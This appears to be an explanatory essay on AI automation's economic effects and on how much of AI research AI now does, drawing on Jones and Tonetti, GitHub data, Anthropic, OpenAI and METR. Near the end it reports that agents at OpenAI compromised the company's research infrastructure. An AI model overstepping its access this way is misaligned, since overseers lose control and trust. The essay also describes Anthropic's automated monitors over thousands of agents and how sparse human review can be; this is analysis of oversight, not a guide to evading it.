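Most of the gain comes when few tasks are left to automate. In the last column, automating the first half of the tasks raises output from 1 to 4, and going from 90% to 99% raises it from 100 to 10,000. Output grows by the same factor each time the share of tasks left to people halves, so going from 98% to 99% multiplies output by as much as going from zero to 50%.

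The enormous numbers at the bottom are not forecasts. They hold only if AI's output on the automated tasks is free and unlimited, but AI needs chips, electricity and, for physical work, robots. They also depend on displaced workers being good at the remaining tasks.

Jones and Tonetti apply the idle-workers formula to the US economy, with tasks weighted by their share of GDP. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by 0.7% if σ is 0.25. They then suppose that AI does all cognitive work with infinite productivity. They put cognitive work at a third of GDP, so at their preferred σ of 0.3, GDP rises by only 18%. At 0.5 it rises by 50%, and at 0.75 it more than triples.

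The 18% figure depends on σ and on the assumption that displaced workers stay idle. If everyone displaced from cognitive work moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, labour on those tasks would double and the same model would give a rise of about 48%. A real economy would probably fall between the two, since some accountants could retrain as electricians and others couldn't.

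### What seventy years of automation suggest

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much automation contributed to past growth. From official statistics on output, labour and capital, they infer that each worker's effective contribution in US private business grew by 2.3% a year between 1950 and 2023. Part of that growth came from automation, because machines took over some tasks and left more workers for each of the others. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, this shift of workers adds x/(1 − σ) to yearly growth, by the moving-workers formula.

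No statistical agency records x, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks of each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. It estimated that the automated share of private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, that adds 2.4% a year, slightly more than the whole 2.3%. People getting better at their tasks and all general improvements therefore contributed between −0.1% and 0% a year combined.

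Total factor productivity still grew by 1.2% a year, so improving machines must have supplied the remaining 1.3 points. Capital received only 35% of income, and improvements in machines raise total productivity in proportion to that share. To add 1.3 points, machines must have improved at their tasks by about 3.6 percentage points a year more than people did at theirs. The gap was at least 3 points in every sector studied, including 3.2 in agriculture and 9.5 in the computer industry.

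These are lower bounds if the tasks that firms automate use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's observation that machines tend to find easy what people find hard. The ratings from ChatGPT are a more serious weakness. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the lower bound for private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the lower bound for software becomes negative. The estimate is also sensitive to σ. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.5 and reported a gap of at least 5 points. It is therefore plausible that machines improve faster than people, but better data are needed to support the 3-point estimate.

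The accounting also suggests why automation may add little at first. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes slightly cheaper than a person, so the switch initially saves almost nothing. The gain comes in later years, as the machine keeps improving and the person would not have. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while existing machines improved as they did, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth. This explanation only partly applies to AI, which is already far cheaper than a person for some tasks, such as routine emails, so a firm that hands those over saves money at once.

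### Simulations of growth under AI

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model. Automation helps people find new ideas, and new ideas improve machines, which leads to more automation. They run the model at two speeds.

If machines keep improving as they have in private business as a whole, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, and the result appears only because nothing in the model stops growth from accelerating.

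In the slower simulation, it makes almost no difference for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over all tasks or leave 3% to people forever. After that, growth explodes under full automation. If the last 3% of tasks are never automated, growth instead falls towards the rate at which people improve at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. They suggest these tasks might include running a kindergarten classroom or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

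Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers are preliminary, and they have changed. The January version put income in 2060 at 19% above trend instead of 13%. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) argues that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. In May slides with the same title, Jones raised the faster simulation's growth rate for 2040 from just under 10% to 13%.

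Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even this is too slow, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the divide largely to economists' belief that weak links seriously constrain growth. Both explanations matter, but the speed of automation is easier to check against recent evidence.

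Jones and Tonetti describe their two simulations as extremes, but in the faster one, machines initially take over only about 4% of the remaining tasks a year. On the Remote Labor Index, the share of freelance projects that the best agent failed fell by 40% in little more than a year, from 97.5% to 58.7%. That index measures what AI can do on one kind of work, and firms will hand over tasks much more slowly than that ability improves. Still, the history of the computer industry is not a convincing upper limit on the pace of automation. If machines took over 10% of the remaining tasks each year and σ were 0.3, x/(1 − σ) would be about 14% a year, provided there were enough machines to do all the automated work.

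Windows on Theory considers a much faster case in which the share of tasks longer than a given length is inversely proportional to that length, and AI's time horizon doubles every six months. The share left to people then halves every six months, and AI goes from doing half of all tasks to 97% in two years. The essay calls this assumption extremely aggressive, since it ignores how long firms take to adopt AI. Under the moving-workers formula with σ at 0.5, output would also have to rise from 4 times its starting value to about 1,000 times in those two years, and nobody could build the machines that fast. The shortage of machines would then limit growth, even if hardly any human bottlenecks were left.

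### More code, few more releases

Software is now the best place to look for bottlenecks, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and collaborate on code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today use it privately.

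The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work alone and submit a finished change. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
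|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A developer with these AI tools makes 180% more commits but only 30% more releases, because AI has sped up the steps between a commit and a release much less. Somebody still has to review the changes, fit them together and decide that the product is ready.

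Demirer and colleagues found that the pattern fits an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. Under the idle-workers formula, that elasticity means output would rise by 26% if writing code were half the work behind a release and no longer took any effort. Their own model has six stages, so the 26% is close to 30% partly by luck.

The model also assumes that human effort at the later stages stays fixed. If developers used some of the time they saved to do more reviewing, the elasticity would probably have to be even lower to explain such a small rise in releases.

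But bottlenecks may not explain the whole drop. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, because an agent might write 300 lines to do what a person would do in 50. Counting releases also misses any increase in the number of features in each release. The study has little information on quality and leaves out software that companies build for internal use. It is also not a randomised trial, although the developers who adopted AI showed no unusual trend beforehand.

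The same researchers examined four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in some stores and hardly at all in others. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps attracted almost no users. The extra apps may be bad, or customers may not have found them yet. Either way, even the 30% rise in releases probably overstates how much more useful software people got.

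### Reorganising work around the bottleneck

One reply is that these bottlenecks reflect how firms organised work when code was expensive. A software company that spent most of its payroll on writing code had no reason to employ many reviewers. Once code is cheap, the company can retrain programmers as reviewers, let AI check routine changes, or stop reviewing changes that could do little harm. Customers can also buy more of what AI makes cheap. On this view, σ is low in the first few years and higher in the long run. Some human steps may also turn out to be unnecessary, a possibility that the economist Pascual Restrepo includes in a theory discussed later in connection with wages.

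Retraining alone could raise output a lot. If half the tasks become free and σ is 0.25, output rises by 26% if the freed workers stay idle and by 152% if they move to the bottleneck. The GitHub data show little sign of such a change so far. Autocomplete increased lines of code by 228% but releases by only 10%, and interactive agents increased lines by 741% but releases by only 20%. The two gains in releases add up to the full 30%, which seems to leave nothing for the autonomous agents. But developers have had agents only since early 2025, and a company can take longer than that to reorganise a department.

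Jones and Tonetti's best evidence for the long run is the share of income that goes to computers. If firms could easily replace other inputs with computing, this share would grow as computing got cheaper. In US private business, the share paid for information technology instead fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, while computing power grew enormously. Firms had more than two decades to reorganise around cheap computers, but people still had to do the tasks that computers couldn't. Jones and Tonetti also cite studies that mostly put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in general at 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits for σ because the estimates include firms' ability to automate more tasks when wages rise.

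That last point weakens the reply about reorganisation but doesn't refute it. A company that lets AI review code has automated another task, which raises f but may leave σ unchanged. Earlier computers couldn't review code, draft a contract or answer a customer's complaint, so their history is weak evidence of how quickly AI will take over such bottlenecks. The optimists therefore have a stronger case that few tasks will stay human for long than that the economy can do without the ones that do. Some bottlenecks also aren't human tasks. In AI research, for example, the scarce input may be computing power.

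It is hard to predict how long reorganisation will take. Jones notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the US government's 2005 DARPA race for driverless vehicles.

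## How much of AI research do AI systems already do?

The companies that build AI systems also use them for AI research, meaning the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Anthropic says AI now writes most of its code, and OpenAI says AI can carry out well-defined research tasks there, but both say people still choose what to study.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides AI development into engineering (writing code, building infrastructure and overseeing model training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next). To judge AI's share, it is more useful to distinguish carrying out work from choosing it. A junior employee might repair a broken export button, a more experienced one might find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next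 quarter. Anthropic reports that Claude can now take on vague problems like the slow network without people supplying the method. It is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

Claude compares best with people at running well-specified experiments. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up by an average of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview by about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The 52-fold figure doesn't carry over to real training runs, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The comparison with the researcher is fair, but it covers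 only a task whose goal and scoring someone had already set.

### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

O\*NET is little help in dividing AI research into tasks. Its closest occupation, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", has 15 tasks. The first is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which could describe nearly everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a dedicated list of over sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running things, analysing results, and communicating them.

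Each category has subcategories. "Run", for example, covers watching training runs and catching problems, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the service that customers use stable. Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI might automate the parts at very different times. It also made finer divisions among tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a new training recipe, because people disagree about whether AI can learn taste.

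Epoch AI then rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic has adopted the scale and calls the ratings automation levels, or AL0 to AL5.

| Level | Name | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | People sometimes use AI to look things up, brainstorm or polish a write-up |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, and a person drives and reviews everything |
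| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| AL4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

AL2 and AL3 are forms of augmentation. AL4 comes close to automation, although the person may still correct the AI's course along the way.

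Epoch AI rated the 62 tasks on the list, according to Globaia, a website that redraws published data on AI. AI already leads in writing code, reviewing it, generating training data and launching runs. Choosing what to work on, deciding what to release and allocating computing power are all rated AL1, and no task is rated AL5. The ratings describe how researchers usually work, not the most AI could do.

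Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective. The list also describes how people do AI research today, and AI systems might not need every step. For example, a researcher writes a memo to summarise the main findings for colleagues, but AI systems might share findings in some other way. More seriously, nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over before progress sped up sharply. An average over sixty tasks could rise a long way while the most important task stayed at AL1.

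### Anthropic's automation index

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index that applies the scale to its own work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August (AL4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, where AI would find a problem, decide what to do, build and test a solution, and deploy it with nobody involved.

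*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured how much of its research work AI does. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of which are the most specific categories. Claude then investigated how people carry out each kind of task and how much of it AI does, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level of AI involvement.

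The share of work at AL4 rose unevenly, according to Globaia, from 1% in March to 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June, 22% in July and 26% in August. A year earlier, most of the work was at AL2. Part of the unevenness may come from counting only work above a cutoff. If many tasks are just below AL4, a modest improvement in the model can move many of them past it at once, and the index then rises by more than the work has changed.

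Since Claude did most of the rating, Anthropic compared its ratings with those of staff. They matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. The 97% figure is weak evidence, because with nearly all the work at AL3 or AL4, most ratings would be within one level of each other anyway. Two members of staff who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so human raters would not obviously have produced a better index. But this also means that the people who do this work often disagree about its level, and the 26% depends on exactly where "collaborates" ends and "leads" begins.

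The sample also has problems. Anthropic took it from July, when some kinds of work already took very little effort with Claude. If staff now do more of that work, it may take up more of the sample, as pull requests did in METR's example of the software engineer. Work that leaves few written traces, such as a conversation that ends a project, is easy to miss. Like any such share, the 26% would change if Anthropic weighted the tasks by hours, by pay or by how much they improve the finished model.

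It is also unclear how closely people supervise the work that Claude leads. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent takes it, and a second one flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour, not mediocre research, so staff may well check far more of the research than those 50 transcripts. But nobody can follow 30,000 agents step by step, and "a person supervises" can mean anything from careful reading to a quick approval.

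### What the code counts leave out

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. That figure covers lines that reach production. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. That doesn't fit perfectly with the 80% figure. If 20% of the code wasn't Claude's, each engineer would still be merging about 1.6 times as much other code as in 2024, at a time when one employee hadn't written any for about five months. This is probably because, as Anthropic says, its system for crediting code to Claude has gaps and the remaining lines include code that other programs generated automatically.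 If engineers type no more code than they did in 2024, they write at most an eighth of the total. Claude's share of lines is therefore probably higher than 80%.

The share of code that AI writes probably far overstates its share of the work. A post from Redwood Research, a group that works on AI safety, estimates that when AI writes 90% of the code, engineers are probably less than twice as productive, not ten times, because AI lets people generate a lot of code of very low value. Anthropic says that an eightfold increase in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues supports both claims, since it found that releases rose far less than lines of code.

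Some of the extra code also does jobs that people would have left undone. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. As with Cunningham's literature reviews, counting those four years as work that AI took over from people would greatly exaggerate AI's share of the work.

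Human review has become the bottleneck now that there is so much more code to check, and Anthropic has Claude review every proposed change as well. When the company tested this reviewer on old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of Claude.ai, so people would still have had to find the rest.

### Staff estimates

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 employees on its research teams about how much more they get done with AI. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes most of the work that people did only because AI made it easy. The answers are still guesses, because no one in the poll had recently done the same job without AI. Anthropic expects that the true uplift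 was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Others doubt the number more strongly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats a real fourfold gain as a reason to expect advanced AI much sooner, and describes measuring such gains more accurately as hard but doable.

Self-reported productivity gains have since grown much larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR saw the polls and considered them very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People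 answered with little effort, and a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company, since a researcher can write twelve experiments in the time one used to take and still have to wait for the same chips as everyone else.

### Can Claude choose the next step?

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement, the part of research where AI does least. It reviewed real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each of 129 sessions, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour. It then showed various models the session only up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher proposed the better step.

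The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview in 64%. Anthropic had picked moments at which it already knew that the researcher had gone wrong, so the 64% is misleading on its own. At another 127 moments, where the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models only about 20% of the time.

If both results hold and researchers take a detour in a fraction x of their decisions, the judge would prefer Claude in 0.64x + 0.20(1 − x) of cases. This exceeds one half only when x is above 68%, so following Claude every time would be better overall only if researchers went astray in more than two-thirds of their decisions. A tool that reliably recognised these decisions in advance would be valuable, but in this test Anthropic recognised them afterwards.

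The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either number by itself, since every model was tested on the same moments. But it concerns only the next step in an investigation a person had already chosen to start. Whether to study crashes at all or give the chips to another team is a bigger decision, and an automated judge can't score it by reading to the end of the session. Anthropic replies that great insights are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the kind of work Claude does well. That may be right, but then the choice of what to scale up matters even more, because each choice leads to far more work.

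### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate or how much human direction is allowed, so it is hard to say what would have counted as missing the goal.

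The supporting data show that people still step in often. Over about six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which agents succeeded. An automated classifier judged success, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

OpenAI's researchers use the agents heavily. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. Like the agent-hours at Anthropic, these figures measure how much AI runs, not how much it gets done.

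OpenAI also used Epoch AI's list to sort the text and code that its agents produce. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. That category has kept growing, and technical help and monitoring of training runs have also grown notably. Researchers now post fewer questions on one of the main internal help channels, and one team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments because so few came. High-level planning is still a very small part of what the agents write.

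Counting text probably understates planning, though, because a decision to drop a project takes a sentence, while its code may have taken thousands of lines. The better evidence is OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since January 2025, but OpenAI had much more computing power by then, so it can't attribute the whole increase to AI.

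### METR's checks on Anthropic

Nearly all these figures come from companies that sell AI. METR (2026) has checked some of Anthropic's. In May 2026, it reviewed the automated-research section of the company's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff use the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to them. It also objected that Anthropic had paid too little attention to the period before full automation, when AI could speed up research substantially while people are still involved. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it doesn't apply to Mythos Preview.

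METR later got much better access, and from 12 August to 29 October it interviewed staff and studied unpublished data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Infobae reports that researchers told METR they make most of their progress with AI's help, and that fully autonomous contributions play a small part so far but may soon play a larger one. In Globaia's summary, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. This fits the index, which puts a quarter of the work at AL4 and none at AL5. The talk of twelvefold productivity fits less well with METR's estimate that the whole company's progress on well-specified tasks was only about twice as fast as before.

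Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, and he promised a report with the company's own analysis within weeks. This reason is serious, but Anthropic also has an obvious interest in keeping its methods to itself, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted.

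METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### What companies could publish

*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Existing benchmarks can't fill the gap because they have the same limits as any clean, self-contained test. The most useful additions would be figures that companies can take from their own accounts and records, without asking a model or an employee how helpful AI has been.

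One possible measure of how much AI research AI systems do is capital's share of research spending, meaning the share of the budget that goes to computing power and equipment instead of people. If AI takes over researchers' tasks, spending should shift from salaries to computing. But the share can also rise for other reasons. A company that spends $200 million on researchers and $800 million on computing has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its computing spending to train a bigger model, the share rises to 89%, even if AI hasn't taken over any tasks.

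Records of how researchers spend their time would be harder to misread. When AI speeds up coding, researchers' time should shift to whatever AI can't do, as OpenAI expects. If researchers used to spend half the week writing code and now spend most of it reviewing AI's results, review has become the bottleneck. If they now spend most of it waiting for experiments to finish, the bottleneck is computing power, and a better coding agent would help very little.

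Companies could also report every case in which an AI system works against the people in charge of it. These reports would test whether people are really supervising the work that AI leads, though they wouldn't measure how much research AI does. On 20 July, for example, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used for training.

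## Will a growing AI share of AI research speed up AI progress?

Anthropic uses Claude to build the next version of Claude. If that version is better at research, it can do more of the work on the version after it, which may come sooner or be a bigger improvement. People often call this loop recursive self-improvement. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

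A growing AI share of AI research might not speed up AI progress, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. Better AI researchers might then do no more than keep progress from slowing. Whitfill and Cunningham, both of METR, note that some people call any feedback "recursive self-improvement", while others reserve the term for feedback that makes growth speed up, or for AI that improves itself without people. A clearer question is whether AI progress can keep accelerating with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

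### The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reduces this question to one inequality. Its model tracks algorithmic efficiency, the part of effective compute that comes from better algorithms. How fast researchers raise this efficiency depends partly on how high it already is. The model describes each such dependence with an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%.

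Efficiency affects the speed of discovery directly, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors have estimated this elasticity to be well below 1, so steady growth in those industries takes more and more research effort. Efficiency also has an indirect effect through AI, since better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a path by multiplying the elasticities along it. If 1% more efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 0.8%, the path through AI has a strength of 0.4.

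Progress becomes self-sustaining when the strengths of all the paths add up to more than 1:

(direct effect of efficiency on discovery) + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

If the sum is 0.8 and efficiency doubles, discovery becomes 1.74 times as fast. It would have to become twice as fast for efficiency to keep growing at the same percentage rate, so the growth rate falls by 13%. If the sum is 1.2, the same doubling makes discovery 2.3 times as fast, and the growth rate rises by 15%.

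This condition doesn't include AI's share of the research. Even if AI did all the research, progress could still slow down if new ideas became hard enough to find.

### Fifteen percent per point

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI and experiments into a single quantity called research effort, and rearrange the inequality:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

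The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. According to a 2024 estimate, algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Research effort, measured by the number of staff at leading companies and the stock of AI chips, has also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each doubling of effective compute has raised the score by about 4.5 points, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5 on their scale. The remaining factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15, so progress sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research effort by more than 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

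The actual gain per point seems to be below the 15% threshold. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025. Studies at that time could not show that AI made programmers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's research staff said they were four times as productive with Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At 15% per point, the total gain would have been roughly tenfold.

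The 9% average is probably too high, because it relies on the staff's own estimates and because research effort includes experiments as well as staff productivity. But the latest points may add much more than the early ones. If the return had risen steadily from zero over those 16 points, it would now be about 17%, already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, and point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

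The threshold is also uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The table shows the threshold recalculated for four estimates the paper cites, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

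With the highest estimate, which also covers improvements outside the main training run, the threshold is 9%. But research effort may now be growing more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency isn't growing faster to match, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

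Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft", and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Their caution seems right. The calculation helps show which quantities companies should measure, but it is weak evidence that the loop is still below the threshold.

### Spurts, narrow gains and revenue

A feedback loop that starts above the threshold may later fall below it. AI helps most with algorithms whose results a computer can check, such as code that runs faster on a chip. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes one of two equally costly steps in training nearly free, the total cost only halves. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, software that already gets 50% of a chip's maximum performance can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

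They also consider that the acceleration might stay narrow. AI might improve very fast at optimising algorithms, programming and mathematics, because it can check its own answers there, and much more slowly at work with no clear test of success. AI would still keep speeding up AI research, since that needs only the skills that improve algorithms, but the rest of the economy would gain much less.

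There is also a slower loop through investment, as in GATE, in which the companies' own revenue pays for more chips and data. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of that rise comes from Anthropic, which has grown about tenfold a year and now makes up more of the total. The 15% threshold leaves this loop out, so the real threshold could be somewhat lower. But investors still fund much of the companies' spending, and they can change their minds faster than customers do.

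### From eight times the code to less than twice the progress

A large rise in what AI produces can lead to a much smaller rise in the pace of research. Kwa, also at METR, examined this for Anthropic's best-known figure, the eightfold increase in code merged per engineer. He wanted to estimate the researcher uplift, which is how much faster researchers would have to work at everything they do to match the benefit they get from AI.

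He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In the simplest economic model, the uplift is then

8^0.5 = 2.8

The uplift hardly depends on how easily code can substitute for other research work. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, researchers move the time they save to other tasks, so they could merge eight times as much code only if AI made coding 23 times faster per hour. That frees a lot of time, and the uplift is 2.75. If the elasticity is 2, they spend more time coding, so a 4.8-fold speed-up is enough to explain the same increase in code, and the uplift is 2.9.

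AI probably speeds up low-stakes coding more than important coding. After adjusting for this, Kwa estimates an uplift between 2.3 and 2.7 and settles on about 2.5.

Research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

pace of research = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With the same computing power, an uplift of 2.5 makes research 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5, which Kwa thinks basically requires AI to automate more than 90% of coding.

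Some of Kwa's colleagues think he infers too much from one number. AI may write longer code for the same result. In METR's trial from early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, and correcting for a factor near the middle of that range lowers Kwa's uplift to about 2. People also have AI write code they would never have bothered to write themselves, and some may do so because they enjoy it. Nate Rush, another METR researcher, finds a twofold uplift plausible but suggests that the real increase in useful code may be closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. With a 2.5-fold increase, Kwa's formulas give an uplift of 1.6 and research that is only 1.3 times as fast.

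The GitHub data support Rush. By Kwa's simplest formula, the 17-fold increase in lines of code there would make developers about four times as productive, but releases rose by only 30%. Release counts don't capture all of the benefit, and Anthropic's researchers may direct AI better than the average developer. Still, a method that overestimates productivity this much outside Anthropic probably overestimates it somewhat inside too. Kwa's main counterargument is that he assumed AI helps only with code. If AI also makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, his simplest estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2.

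### Can more researchers replace more chips?

Computing power limits AI research because researchers need it to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about a tenth of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If AI produces ten times as many ideas with the same number of chips, most of the ideas will have to wait to be tested.

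How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. Greenblatt's formula implies an elasticity of 1, at which more labour always helps. The table shows results for different elasticities, using his weights and a fixed amount of computing power.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
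| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 13 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.8 | 35 | No limit |

At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a company that suddenly had unlimited excellent AI researchers would make progress only 2.2 times as fast. At 2, a hundred times the labour would make progress 35 times as fast. The debate about an intelligence explosion is largely about which value is right.

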